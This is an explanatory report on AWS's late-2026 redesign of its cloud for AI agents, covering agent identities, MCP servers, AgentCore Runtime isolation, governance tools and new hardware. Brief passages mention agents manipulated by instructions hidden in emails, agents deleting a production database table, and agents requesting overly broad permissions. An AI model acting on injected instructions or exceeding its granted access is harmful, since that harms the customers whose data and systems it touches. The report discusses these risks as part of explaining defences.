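# How AWS is redesigning its cloud for AI agents as customers

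## What AWS announced and why it calls AI agents customers

On 1 December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, presented AI agents as a new class of customer and announced services it had built or reworked for them. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, made the announcement in the opening keynote of re:Invent, the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans and carries out a task over many steps by calling tools (other programs that do a particular job), with little or no human input between steps.

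*Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Garman telling the audience that "the agent is an important new customer that we're listening closely to." He made a stronger claim in an interview before the keynote, published the same day as *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift* (Furrier, 2026), saying that "agents are customers" and calling them "the super users of the cloud today". On stage, he said that agents "are becoming" the super users "of data", and Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) also uses the version about data. This claim is much smaller because it covers heavy use of databases rather than the whole cloud, and it is easier to defend because it describes a trend rather than a present fact.

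### What AWS sells, and what an agent needs from it

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out computing power, storage, databases and many finished software services over the internet. Customers pay by the hour, the gigabyte or the request. AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026) describes AWS as the world's leading cloud provider. AWS organises its services around the account, which holds everything a customer runs there and is the unit AWS bills.

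When a person starts a server by clicking through a web page, the page sends a request to an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Most programs send these requests directly. Before AWS carries out a request, its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system checks whether this identity may perform this action on this resource. Programs usually get their permissions through an IAM role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily, without a permanent password or key. For example, a nightly backup program might take on a role that lets it read one database and write to one storage location. The Security Token Service (STS) issues the program credentials for that role that expire after a set time.

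IAM applies its rules the same way whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model wrote the request, so an agent with credentials can use AWS without any redesign. Because AWS has served software since it opened, a redesign for agents is justified only if they behave differently from earlier software.

AWS already offers Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers call AI models from Amazon and other companies. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and customers pay for it by the model token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. AWS also offers Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for running agents, connecting them to tools, identifying them and monitoring them.

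A company might use Bedrock and AgentCore together to run an agent that handles refunds. The agent's code runs in AgentCore Runtime and sends the customer's complaint to a model through Bedrock. The model's output calls for the order record, so the agent requests it through AgentCore Gateway, the entry point for its tool calls. AgentCore Identity supplies the credential the order system requires. The record comes back, the model produces the next step, and the cycle repeats until the refund goes through or the agent hands the case to a person.

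AgentCore was well over a year old at the time of the keynote. AWS News Feed's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* (2025) dates the first preview to 16 July 2025, and introductions to the Identity and Gateway parts followed that August. At re:Invent in December 2025, AWS added tools for evaluating the quality of an agent's work and a set of controls, called Policy, on what an agent may do. Policy became generally available in thirteen regions (geographical clusters of AWS data centres) in March 2026, according to AWS's *Relevant News for N. Virginia*. It sits outside the agent's own code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent. S&P Global (2026), an outside observer, judged that AgentCore's identity, authorization and audit functions made agents more viable in regulated industries. Some of what AWS now describes as a foundation for agents was therefore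 already available to customers, and the December announcements add to it.

### The argument for a redesign

Garman starts from a contrast with the early cloud. Furrier recalls the arrival of EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, which Garman helped develop. EC2 let developers get a server through an API, whereas start-ups previously had to buy machines and rent space for them before they could write an application. That cloud was for human developers, who chose the services, wrote programs that called them in a fixed pattern, and could wait a minute or two for a new server because it would then run for days or months.

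Furrier uses data analysis to illustrate the change. A human analyst submits a query, reads the result and decides what to ask next, so the pace depends on human attention. An agent given the same question can split it into hundreds or thousands of queries, run them at once, assemble the answers, look for gaps and start again. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of AWS traffic, but the engineering consequence is real.

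Garman told Furrier, "Agents want their compute infrastructure in milliseconds." Short delays matter more to agents because they process results faster than people do. Suppose a query takes ten seconds and an analyst spends two minutes on the result. A database that answers in one second would cut the total from 130 seconds to 121, a saving of about 7% that the analyst would hardly notice. If an agent needs only two seconds to process the same result, the faster database cuts its total from twelve seconds to three, a saving of 75%. Startup time also matters more when the work is short. A minute's wait is trivial for a server that will run for a month, but far too long for one that an agent needs for five seconds.

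Agents also change the pattern of load. Fifty analysts working at the pace just described send about 23 queries a minute in total. An agent that sends a thousand at once matches more than forty minutes of their queries, and then perhaps sends nothing for an hour. A company that keeps enough machines running for the burst pays for idle capacity the rest of the time, but with fewer machines, everyone has to wait. CBINEWS's *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (2026), a long account of the conference from the Chinese trade press, makes a similar comparison between people, who send requests every few seconds or minutes, and agents, which chain database queries and model calls together at machine speed.

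The main difference between agents and ordinary programs, which also send requests faster than any person, is that nobody writes down an agent's requests in advance. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Garman's keynote: "Agents' flexibility comes from the fact that they're instructed with intentions and goals." An administrator can read a conventional program, list the actions it performs and permit only those. An agent's actions aren't known until it is at work, and they may differ from one run to the next. Broad permissions expose the company using the agent to mistakes, while narrow ones may stop the agent halfway. Albertson quotes AWS's answer from a presentation on the eve of the keynote by Neha Rungta, a director of applied science in the AWS identity group: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

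*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Garman, the chief executive, illustrated the problem of trust in the keynote by saying that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops leaves a success rate of about 35%. Raising the 99.9% chance of getting one loop right to the power of 1,000 gives about 37%, close to his figure. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any single error ruins the task. Real agents often notice a failed step and try again, and some mistakes do no harm, so 35% is not an estimate of how often agents succeed in practice. The formula still shows how much checking each step can help. If a check caught and corrected nine errors in ten, the error rate per loop would fall to 0.01% and the chance of finishing without an error would rise to about 90%.

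Most organisations now get that check from people, who review each step an agent takes, Mzekandaba writes. Reviewing a thousand steps would use up most of the labour that the agent was meant to save. Garman said that customers often name trust as what keeps them from putting agents into production. AWS has a commercial interest in that claim, because at the same event it launched a product meant to provide that trust. Outside the company, Albertson notes that breaches and unplanned intrusions had made the security of agents a central topic during 2026. *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (Faye, 2026) reports that Furrier, also an analyst at theCUBE, thinks enterprises need provable security before they will let agents act as the cloud's new customers.

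It is less clear how much of its cloud AWS must rebuild for agents. CBINEWS describes a complete reconstruction, from chips and networks up to identity and rules, but Garman was more restrained about at least one layer. He told the keynote audience that Graviton, the general-purpose processor AWS designs for its own servers, "is a fantastic option for agents" because, although the architecture of agents may be new, "the underlying hardware is not". An agent spends much of its time doing what other programs do, such as reading files, running code and waiting for replies. For that work, AWS is selling a newer version of a familiar processor. The case for new design is stronger for start-up time, bursts of queries, identity and permissions, where the differences between agents and other programs matter more.

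### In what sense an agent is a customer

"Customer" can mean the party that uses a service, chooses it or pays for it. Agents use AWS, and Garman's phrase "super users of the cloud" implies that they use it more than anyone else. Checking that would require the share of API requests, computing hours or revenue that comes from software controlled by a model. Garman gives no such figure in his statements about super users, and neither does Amazon's news brief, which repeats the phrase. Garman also said that inference "is where we are seeing the most growth", but that remark doesn't include a growth rate, and inference serves chatbots, translation and document search as well as agents.

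Knight (2026), in *AI agents become the new developers AWS must win at re:Invent*, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is spending more than $110 billion on AWS. That figure measures one AI developer's spending, so it doesn't show that agents are customers. Some of the computing capacity Anthropic buys will run models for other people's agents, but some will train new models or answer people's questions, and in every case Anthropic is the customer on the contract.

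Counting automated requests would not settle the matter either, because the total would not show how many came from agents. Automated traffic also includes crawlers, which fetch web pages in bulk, scripts, which repeat fixed steps, and the ordinary software behind shops, banks and games. Its volume was enormous even without agents. AWS reported that during Prime Day, Amazon's sales event in June 2026, ElastiCache, a service that keeps frequently used data in fast memory, peaked at 2.3 quadrillion requests a day. Requests to this kind of service come mostly from application code fetching data such as a price or a session record.

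AWS may have trouble telling which requests come from agents. The Taiwanese report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) explains that companies have often let several programs and agents share one IAM role because they had no easy way to give each its own identity. Requests under a shared role look alike from outside. If a coding agent on a developer's laptop uses the developer's own credentials, its requests look like the developer's. AWS can count sessions in AgentCore, where it knows that an agent is running, but that count would miss agents that run elsewhere.

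In the interview, Furrier asked whether winning the next generation of developers increasingly means winning the agents themselves, and Garman agreed. The reasoning goes back to the early cloud, when developers picked AWS for their own projects and their employers ended up paying for it. If a person now asks a coding agent for a working application and leaves the details open, the agent's model may determine which database or cloud the application uses. A provider whose services are easy for a model to find and operate then has an advantage, just as good manuals once attracted programmers. How often agents make such choices freely is unknown. Large companies have usually chosen a cloud provider and approved a list of services long before any agent starts work.

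AWS still bills the person or company that holds the account. AWS has moved slightly closer to treating AI agents as customers in the everyday sense in its Marketplace, where other firms sell software, though any credit card an agent uses there still belongs to a person or company. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) links to a report that the Marketplace now lets AI agents buy software and accepts credit cards from buyers without an AWS account.

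"We at AWS love to be customer obsessed," Garman told Furrier just before adding that agents are customers. Inside Amazon, calling something a customer also means that product teams should design for its needs. This is probably the most accurate reading of the slogan, and it makes sense without usage figures.

Calling AI agents customers is also good marketing. AFP says AWS hopes to win businesses over with stronger safeguards and lower prices as Microsoft and Google close the gap. In *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers*, Hof (2026) writes that people have seen Amazon, "sometimes correctly", as falling behind in generative AI. In *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, an analysis for chief information officers, Hinchcliffe (2026) reads the announcements as a bid "to govern the work, not just supply the compute". On that reading, AWS most wants to persuade the executives who decide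 which company's controls will sit between their firm's agents and its systems.

### The announcements and their release stages

AWS releases many products in stages. In a preview, customers can try a product before it is generally available, and AWS may still change its features or price. A gated preview is open only to customers AWS admits. These stages are easy to confuse when AWS launches many products in a week, and Amazon's news brief omits the stage for most of them.

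Greenlight, which enforces a company's rules on its agents, is in preview, according to Millward (2026) in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*. 林 reports that the new identities for agents are also in preview, which customers can test for free in AWS's commercial regions worldwide. Bedrock Gateway's stage is less clear. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) says that AWS "has previewed" dollar limits on model spending, which could mean a formal preview or only a first showing. The table lists the stages as of 5 December 2026, and "Not stated" means that Amazon's brief doesn't give one.

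| Announcement | Purpose | Release stage |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Greenlight | Checks an agent's actions against a company's rules and blocks those that break them | Preview (Millward) |
| IAM for agents | Gives each agent or other running program its own identity and short-lived credentials | Preview, free of charge (林) |
| Amazon Bedrock Gateway | Governs access to AI models and caps spending on them in dollars | "Previewed" (KBY Technologies); otherwise not stated |
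| Smart routing | Directs requests to AI models | Not stated |
| AWS Context | Maps a company's data and business terms so that agents can interpret them | Not stated; free of charge (CBINEWS) |
| DuckDB in Amazon Athena | Brings a fast open-source query engine to an AWS service for querying stored data | Athena first, with Amazon EMR and Amazon Redshift to follow; otherwise not stated |
| AWS Continuum for agents | Extends an existing security product to cover agents | Not stated |
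| AWS Assurance | Helps companies produce evidence that their agents comply with the rules | Not stated |
| Amazon Ergo | An AI model for software engineering and agents' work, with weights that others can download | Not stated; $1 per million input model tokens and $3 per million output (CBINEWS) |
| New chips and servers: Trainium3SR, Trainium4, Graviton5 C9gn, Nitro v7 | Faster inference, and newer hardware for general computing and networking | Trainium4 in "preview"; the others not stated |

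For Trainium4, "preview" probably means an early look at a future chip rather than an offer to rent one.

Several of these products would be useful even if agents did not exist. Faster queries and newer servers help any customer with a lot of data, and Amazon's brief presents Nitro v7 as part of more than a decade of chip design. But Greenlight and the agent identities, both in preview, address problems that agents create or make much worse.

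That week, AWS also announced an integration of OpenAI's GPT-6 with Bedrock, which Albertson describes as a way to power agents for large companies. On 2 December, Amazon announced Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which lets customers build agents that stay inside their own AWS environment (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). It also announced an arrangement for running Claude in a customer's own data centre.

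A company putting an agent into production in December 2026 can limit its tool calls with AgentCore Policy and set its permissions with ordinary IAM roles, neither of which is in preview. AWS has also been adapting older services one at a time. Step Functions, for example, runs fixed sequences of operations across more than 220 other AWS services. Around the start of November, AWS made it available to agents as a tool, so an agent can call a workflow its owners already trust.

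## How agents find and call AWS services

People learn which AWS services exist and how to call them from the AWS console, a set of web pages for running the cloud by hand, or from the manual for the AWS Command Line Interface (CLI), a program that turns typed commands into API requests. Both work less well for agents, so since mid-2025 AWS has been building interfaces that agents can search and call themselves. The main ones were generally available months before the December keynote.

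### Why consoles and command lines suit agents badly

To use the console, an agent has to take a screenshot, have a model work out where the right button is, click it and take another screenshot. These steps produce an API request that the agent could have sent directly. The CLI suits agents better because it is text-based, and coding agents already use it heavily. But the model has to supply the right command, often from memory.

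That memory ends at the model's training cutoff. In the blog post that launched its server for agents, AWS says models may not have been trained on two recent data services, S3 Vectors and Aurora DSQL. It also says that agents asked to build infrastructure tend to issue CLI commands instead of writing templates, which people can review and reuse, and that they write far broader permissions than the job needs. In a user guide, AWS (2026) adds that agents choose the wrong service and keep retrying operations on newer ones. These complaints are plausible, but AWS gives no error rates.

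Describing every operation to the model in advance would not work either. AWS has more than 15,000 API operations. If each description took 200 tokens, the full set would take more than 3 million, and the model would have to keep them in its context at every step of a task that might need only two operations.

### The AWS MCP Server

AWS lets agents find and call its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts. The agent's model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the agent's software sends the call, and the server returns the result.

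The AWS MCP Server appeared in preview at re:Invent 2025. It became generally available on 6 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). It offers eleven tools instead of thousands. Three recommend documentation pages or report which services are available in which Region. The table shows the other eight.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `search_documentation`, `read_documentation` | Find and fetch current AWS documentation |
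| `retrieve_skill` | Loads tested instructions for a particular task |
| `suggest_aws_commands` | Returns the syntax for relevant operations, including new ones |
| `call_aws` | Carries out an API operation |
| `run_script` | Runs a short Python program on AWS's side |
| `get_presigned_url` | Provides a temporary link for uploading or downloading a file |
| `get_tasks` | Checks on a job that is still running |

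The launch post says `call_aws` can carry out any of the 15,000 operations, while the user guide says it can carry out "most" of them. The post also says the tool will support new operations within days of their release.

`run_script` is useful when a task needs many requests. Suppose an agent needs to find which of a company's 300 storage containers keep old versions of files. With `call_aws`, it would need one request to list the containers and 300 more to check them, and every response would pass through the model. With `run_script`, the model writes one program that checks all the containers and returns only the names of those that keep old versions. The program runs with the user's AWS permissions but can't access the user's own files or the wider network.

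Scripts also help agents stay within the server's request limit, which the launch edition of the user guide listed as a sustained three per second for each account in each Region. Customers could not raise it. At that rate, the 301 separate calls would take at least 100 seconds. An agent that sends a thousand queries at once, like the one Furrier describes, would need more than five minutes to complete them. The server suits a coding agent that builds and repairs things on AWS better than a production system with heavy traffic.

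The server is part of the Agent Toolkit for AWS, which also contains the task instructions, called skills. A skill is a folder with a text file that lists steps to follow, operations to call, mistakes to avoid and ways to check the result. Some skills also include scripts. The agent first reads a short description and loads the rest, typically a few thousand tokens, only if the skill fits the task. According to a June notice (AWS, 2026), there are more than 40 skills, and the AWS CLI can now install them and the server in whichever coding agents it finds on a developer's machine. Without the server, agents can still use skills by running the same operations through the CLI.

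### One request from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to create a private bucket (a container for files) in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service.

1. The model reads the request and the server's tool list. It may first search the documentation or load a skill for S3. Neither search needs AWS credentials.
2. The model chooses `call_aws` and writes a command to create a bucket with a particular name in a particular Region.
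3. A small program on the developer's machine, the MCP Proxy for AWS, signs the request with the developer's AWS credentials and sends it to the server.
4. The server verifies the signature, checks the command's syntax and adds two labels showing that the request came through an MCP server. Permission rules can refer to these labels. It then forwards the request to S3.
5. S3 checks the developer's ordinary IAM permissions. If they allow the action, S3 creates the bucket. If they don't, it returns an "access denied" error.
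6. The server passes the response back to the agent, marked as a success or an error, and the model decides what to do next.

S3 makes new buckets private by default, but a careful agent would still make a second call to check the bucket's public-access settings. It would also check the bucket's location. The server uses Northern Virginia if neither the developer's settings nor the request names a Region, even when the customer connects through the server's Frankfurt address. A European company could therefore end up with its files in the United States.

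Since July 2026, developers have been able to skip the proxy and sign in through a browser. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, tried this with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) confirms that the agent's operations ran with the permissions of the chosen IAM role. AWS warns that browser sign-in does not let an agent switch between accounts in one session, so developers who need that must keep the proxy.

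Switching accounts lets an agent compare logs from a company's test and production systems in one conversation. According to AWS (2026), each request specifies which set of credentials to use. The agent writes the request, so it can name the wrong credentials and send a command to the wrong account, although AWS claims there is "no risk" of this.

Agents don't have to use the server. AWS points out in a security post that a coding agent that can run commands on a developer's machine can call AWS directly. Those requests don't carry the server's labels. In the same post, AWS recommends building agents to go through MCP servers where possible.

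### AgentCore Gateway: turning existing systems into tools

The AWS MCP Server gives agents access to AWS's own services, but an agent that handles refunds also needs its company's order records and payment system. Those systems usually have APIs written for other programs. AgentCore Gateway makes these APIs available to agents as MCP tools.

An administrator registers each system with the gateway as a "target". For an ordinary web API, the administrator supplies a machine-readable description of its operations and their inputs, and the gateway offers those operations as tools. When the agent calls one, the gateway converts the call into a normal API request, attaches the credentials the system expects and returns the answer, so the owner of the order system doesn't have to rewrite anything. The gateway can also check each call against a company's policies.

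AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* show that the gateway has supported more kinds of targets since 2025. It began accepting other MCP servers in October 2025 and APIs published through Amazon API Gateway, an older AWS product, that December. A connector for Step Functions workflows followed in October 2026, and one for searching the AWS Marketplace in November. Since June 2026 the gateway has also been able to pass requests to any web address without translating them. This gives a company one place to manage sign-in and rules, but the agent must already be able to use the other system's format.

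With the Step Functions connector, the agent decides when to start a workflow and what input to give it, and the workflow fixes the steps and their order. A refund agent could judge whether a complaint deserves a refund, then start a workflow that verifies the payment, returns the money and notifies the customer. The model might still approve a refund by mistake, but it could not make that workflow skip the payment check. A tool that runs on an MCP server behind the gateway can also pause and ask a person to confirm the refund.

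An ordinary tool call keeps a connection open until the answer arrives. If a report takes forty minutes to compile, the connection may drop first, and the agent may sit idle while it waits. Since October 2026, a tool on an MCP server behind the gateway has been able to return a task number immediately. The agent's software uses that number to check progress, collect the result, supply further input or cancel the job. Where callers sign in with IAM or a signed web token, the gateway ties each task to the caller that started it, so another agent can't collect the result just by learning the number. Both the agent's software and the tool need the version of MCP dated 28 July 2026. With older versions, the agent still has to wait for the call to finish. The AWS MCP Server handles slow operations in a similar way through `get_tasks`.

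### AWS Agent Registry

As a company builds more tools, its teams lose track of what already exists, and one team may build a refund tool that another has already built. AWS Agent Registry is a private catalogue of a company's agents, tools, skills and MCP servers. It entered preview in April 2026, and AWS (2026) announced its general availability on 31 August. Teams submit records, and an approval process controls which ones others can find. People can search the registry, and so can agents, because it is available as an MCP server.

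In November 2026, AWS let callers choose among three kinds of search. Keyword search matches exact terms and can return up to 1,000 records. Semantic search compares meanings, so searching for "give a customer their money back" could find a tool named `refund-order` even though the two share no words. Hybrid search, the default, combines both. Semantic and hybrid searches return at most 20 records, which suits an agent looking for one good tool but not an administrator who wants a complete list.

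The registry can detect agents hosted in AgentCore Runtime, and every AgentCore Gateway, across all the accounts in an organisation. It updates their records as teams create, change or delete them, because a registry that depends on people filling in forms soon goes out of date. It can't detect agents on a laptop or in another cloud, so someone has to register those by hand. Finding a tool in the registry doesn't give an agent permission to use it.

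### WorkSpaces for AI agents

Gateway needs an API or a tool server to connect to, and many older programs have neither. Kerravala (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026*, observes that essential work at most companies still depends on desktop and mainframe software built without an API. WorkSpaces for AI agents gives an agent a cloud desktop where it can use these programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. AWS announced its general availability on 30 June 2026 and suggested using it for insurance claims, patient records and trade settlement (*Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents*, 2026).

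In WorkSpaces Applications, the agent works from screenshots, as it would with the console. To open an insurance claim, for example, it requests a screenshot, and the model finds the claim-number field in the image. The agent then calls one tool to click on the field and another to type the number. A second screenshot shows whether the right record opened. AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server* lists the tools for clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and taking screenshots, and specifies a limit of one agent per session. An operator can watch a session live and cut off the agent's access partway through.

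This method is slow because the model has to interpret a new image after almost every action. An unexpected pop-up can also send a click to the wrong place. AWS offers a shortcut called tool forwarding. If a customer installs an MCP server on the desktop, the agent can call the server's tools directly and use the screen only for the rest. AWS cancels any forwarded call that takes longer than five seconds. AWS says the shortcut improves accuracy and reduces delays and costs, but its announcement includes no figures.

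Kerravala quotes a customer, André Akkerman of the publisher Wolters Kluwer, who says agents can use the company's applications "without us having to rebuild anything." Avoiding a rebuild is the strongest argument for the product, since replacing an old claims system can take years. The quote does not show how often an agent completes a claim correctly.

### Evidence that the interfaces help

No published test appears to measure how much any of these interfaces raises the share of tasks that agents complete. The closest thing is a demonstration in the launch post for the AWS MCP Server, in which Sébastien Stormacq of AWS asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how to store embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text or images) on S3. The agent was using Claude Opus 4.6, whose training data ended in May 2025, two months before S3 Vectors entered preview. At first it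 suggested five workable methods but not S3 Vectors. Once connected to the server, it searched the documentation and recommended the new service.

The demonstration shows that current documentation can fill a gap in a model's knowledge. But it used a single question, chosen because the model could not have learned the answer in training, and the agent only had to name a service, not build anything with it. An agent with ordinary web search might have found the same page.

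AWS's product page for the toolkit also compares agents with and without it. In one example, an agent without the toolkit deletes a production database table. With the toolkit, IAM limits the same agent to read-only access. This is an illustration, not a test, and because the protection comes from IAM, a read-only role would stop the deletion just as well if the agent used the CLI.

A fair comparison would give the same agent the same tasks twice, once with the CLI and web search and once with the AWS MCP Server. It would count completed tasks, mistakes and cost. Customers can already measure part of this with two automated checks that AWS added to AgentCore in August 2026. One checks whether an agent loaded a suitable skill, and the other measures how fully it followed the skill's steps.

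## Computing and model capacity for agents

At every step, an agent's model generates text on AI chips, and then ordinary processors run what the text specifies, such as a database query or a script. AWS has changed the machines for both jobs and the software that starts and stops them. Much of that software was in use before the December keynote, unlike most of the new hardware.

### How agent work loads a computer

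An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. Suppose the model takes eight seconds to reply at each step and the agent's own code then runs for one second. A processor reserved for that agent would be idle almost 90% of the time. Running ten agents on one processor wastes less capacity, but the agents slow each other down whenever several replies arrive together.

Agents can do heavy computing between waits. TMTPost's *Agent抢了模型和芯片的风头*, a Chinese report on the keynote, quotes Garman saying that agents do mathematics in Python, process data and compile Java code. According to the report, he also said that three times as many agent instances (virtual servers) as general-purpose ones burst past 100 gigabits a second of network traffic. It is unclear whether that figure compares numbers or proportions, or how AWS recognises an agent's server. Garman concludes that AWS must build its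 network for peak traffic, not the average.

Agents also need stronger separation between customers than most software does. One copy of a conventional web application can serve thousands of people because programmers wrote and tested the code that keeps their records apart. An agent may write a new program during a conversation and run it at once, before anyone has reviewed it. The program may contain a mistake, or a malicious instruction hidden in an email may have led the model to write harmful code. If two customers' sessions shared one environment, one customer's program might read the other's data.

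Ordinary virtual servers start too slowly for each short session to have its own. Garman said AWS regards thirty seconds as fast for an EC2 server to start.

### One AgentCore Runtime session

AgentCore Runtime gives each session its own microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. A virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system. Containers, a lighter way to package and run programs, usually share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. To escape a microVM, a program has to break through the layer that divides the physical computer into virtual ones, which is much harder than exploiting a shared kernel.

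Suppose a customer writes to a company's refund agent. The message reaches Runtime with an identifier for the new session, and Runtime sets up an environment for that session alone, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's copy of the AWS blog post *Securely launch and scale your agents and tools on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. If no environment is ready, the session begins with a cold start, in which Runtime fetches the agent's container image (a file holding the program and the software it depends on), unpacks it and starts the program. Developers can also upload code without an image, which shortens the start but gives them less control over the software around the agent, according to AWS re:Post's *Minimizing startup latency with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime*.

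The session is active while the agent handles the request. If the agent has to finish a fraud check in the background, its code can answer Runtime's regular health checks with a "busy" signal so that Runtime doesn't treat the session as idle. Once the agent has replied and finished any background work, the session becomes idle, but the microVM stays in place. If the customer asks another question a minute later, the request carries the same identifier and reaches the same microVM, which avoids a second cold start.

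Runtime ends the session after a period of inactivity or when the session reaches its maximum length, which is eight hours according to Cloudvisor, an AWS partner. It then shuts down the microVM and wipes its memory, so anything the agent will need later must be saved elsewhere. The agent can save facts about the customer in AgentCore's memory service. In November 2026, AWS also began letting developers attach their own S3 bucket to a session as if it were a local folder, with a separate folder for each session if they choose.

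A microVM stops one session from reading another session's memory, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with its permissions. If every session has credentials that can read all customer records, a manipulated agent can still request the wrong customer's record from the database.

Use of Runtime is growing, although AWS gives no count of sessions. TMTPost reports that tens of thousands of customers have built agents with AgentCore as a whole, and that they deployed twice as many agents in the past three months as in the previous nine.

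### Faster starts with platform version V2

AWS has also released V2, a second version of the platform underneath these microVMs, and had extended it to 19 Regions by the end of November. The main change is a shorter cold start. V2 starts the program in advance and saves a snapshot of its state. New sessions start from that snapshot, so they skip most of the preparation.

Developers can add to the snapshot with a "warm-up hook", which calls the agent's container twice during preparation. The container first loads into memory whatever every session will need, then on the second call reads the files that sessions read when they start. An agent that uses a web browser, for example, could open the browser before AWS takes the snapshot, so that customers don't wait for it. Developers have to be careful about what they load, because a password that expires after an hour would be useless in a session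 that starts the next day, and data about one customer would end up in every customer's session.

Two limits also rose in November. V2 accepts compressed container images of up to 10 GB, compared with 2 GB on the first version, so a developer can include a small AI model or a large reference file. A session with the default two virtual processors can now hold 250 connections at once instead of 16. An agent with 200 queries to run can now send them all at once, where it previously would have needed at least 13 rounds.

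AWS says V2's cold starts are fast and stay consistent regardless of image size or how many sessions start at once. That consistency would matter a great deal during a burst. But AWS's November notes don't give a start time, so they don't show how close V2 comes to the millisecond starts Garman talks about.

Customers can measure part of this with a metric called OverheadLatency, which covers the time from the arrival of a request to the first byte of the agent's response, excluding the agent's own processing. If a customer waits four seconds and the metric shows 0.3 seconds, a faster platform would hardly help, and the developer should look at the agent's code or the model. If it shows three seconds, most of the delay comes from AWS.

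### Instances for longer and heavier work

Some jobs are too large for a microVM. A V2 session with a fixed resource setting can use at most eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory, and it can reach that limit only in bursts. By August 2026, AWS had added a second option, Instances, which runs agents on EC2 servers in the customer's own account. AgentCore still manages the servers, and the agents use the same APIs, identity controls and monitoring.

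| | MicroVMs | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent runs | Machines AWS operates | EC2 servers in the customer's account |
| Longest session | 8 hours | 14 days |
| Computing power | Up to 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory on V2 | Set by the types of server the customer allows |
| Separation | One microVM for each session | A virtual server, on which agents can share files |
| Best suited to | Many short conversations with different people | Long projects, graphics processors, special software |

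Since November, Instances has supported servers with Nvidia graphics processors, which an agent can use for 3D rendering or to run a model locally. It also supports nested virtual machines, which run inside the agent's own server. An agent building a phone app can use one to test the app on a simulated Android phone.

Instances provides a different kind of isolation. Each EC2 server is a virtual machine, separate from other AWS customers' servers, but agents within it may deliberately share their work. InfoQ (2026) describes an AWS example in which several specialised agents use one directory for code, tests, documentation and security files. Sharing saves them from copying files to one another, but a faulty agent can damage the others' work. An agent that has to run untrusted code can do so in a nested virtual machine, which restores a boundary similar to a microVM's. AWS runs agents on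 Instances without elevated privileges by default, and in its notes it directs developers to the security guidance before they change that.

With Instances, the customer takes on more of the setup. When Classmethod tried it, AWS returned an error because the role that managed the servers lacked permission to create rules for monitoring them. In exchange, files and session data stay on servers in the customer's own account, in a region the customer chooses. This could lead a bank or a government agency to choose Instances. In November, AWS made it available in one of its GovCloud regions, which serve US government work.

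According to InfoQ, AWS encourages customers to combine microVMs and Instances, with a coordinating agent in a microVM that passes long jobs to agents on Instances. For example, a developer could discuss a new feature with the coordinator for five minutes, then leave an agent on an Instance to build and test it overnight.

### Graviton5 and Nitro

Agents need general-purpose processors to run tools. Graphics processors and AI chips are fast because they perform the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Compiling a program or searching files involves many small decisions that depend on one another, which general-purpose processors handle better.

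AWS's Graviton5 processor has 192 cores, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches Graviton5 as custom silicon march continues*. Each core can work on a separate task, so one server can run code for many agents at once. Amazon says the M9g servers built on the chip compute up to 25% faster than the previous generation and run databases 30% faster. These figures come from general workloads. If an agent spends a fifth of its time on tool work, a 25% faster processor would shorten the whole task by only 4%. The case for Graviton5 is therefore more about running many agents on one server at a reasonable cost than about making each agent much faster.

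The new C9gn servers address the bursts of network traffic. They combine Graviton5 with the seventh generation of Nitro, the AWS hardware that handles networking and security, leaving the main processor free for customers' work. Dotson (2026) reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances across infra* that the servers offer up to 600 gigabits a second. An agent would wait at least six seconds for 75 GB of data at 100 gigabits a second, but could receive it in one second at 600 if the storage can deliver it that fast.

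The Nitro v7 card can carry 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as its predecessor. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, quotes Garman as saying it also handles 50% more packets (the small units networks divide data into) and passes messages at ten times the rate. Handling more packets a second should help agents that exchange many short requests with tools. But Garman linked both improvements to machine-learning networks, where thousands of chips work on one model, so ordinary agents may not see gains this large.

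Nitro also matters for code nobody has reviewed. The version in the M9g servers includes the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that keeps virtual machines apart. Amazon says it has proved this separation mathematically, which is stronger evidence than testing because tests can cover only some possible cases. Dotson writes that Nitro's design also prevents anyone at Amazon from reading the data on a customer's server.

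### Amazon Ergo and Trainium3SR

AWS's main model announcement was Amazon Ergo, built for software engineering and agent work. It is generally available, according to Hinchcliffe. Ergo is an open-weights model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own hardware.

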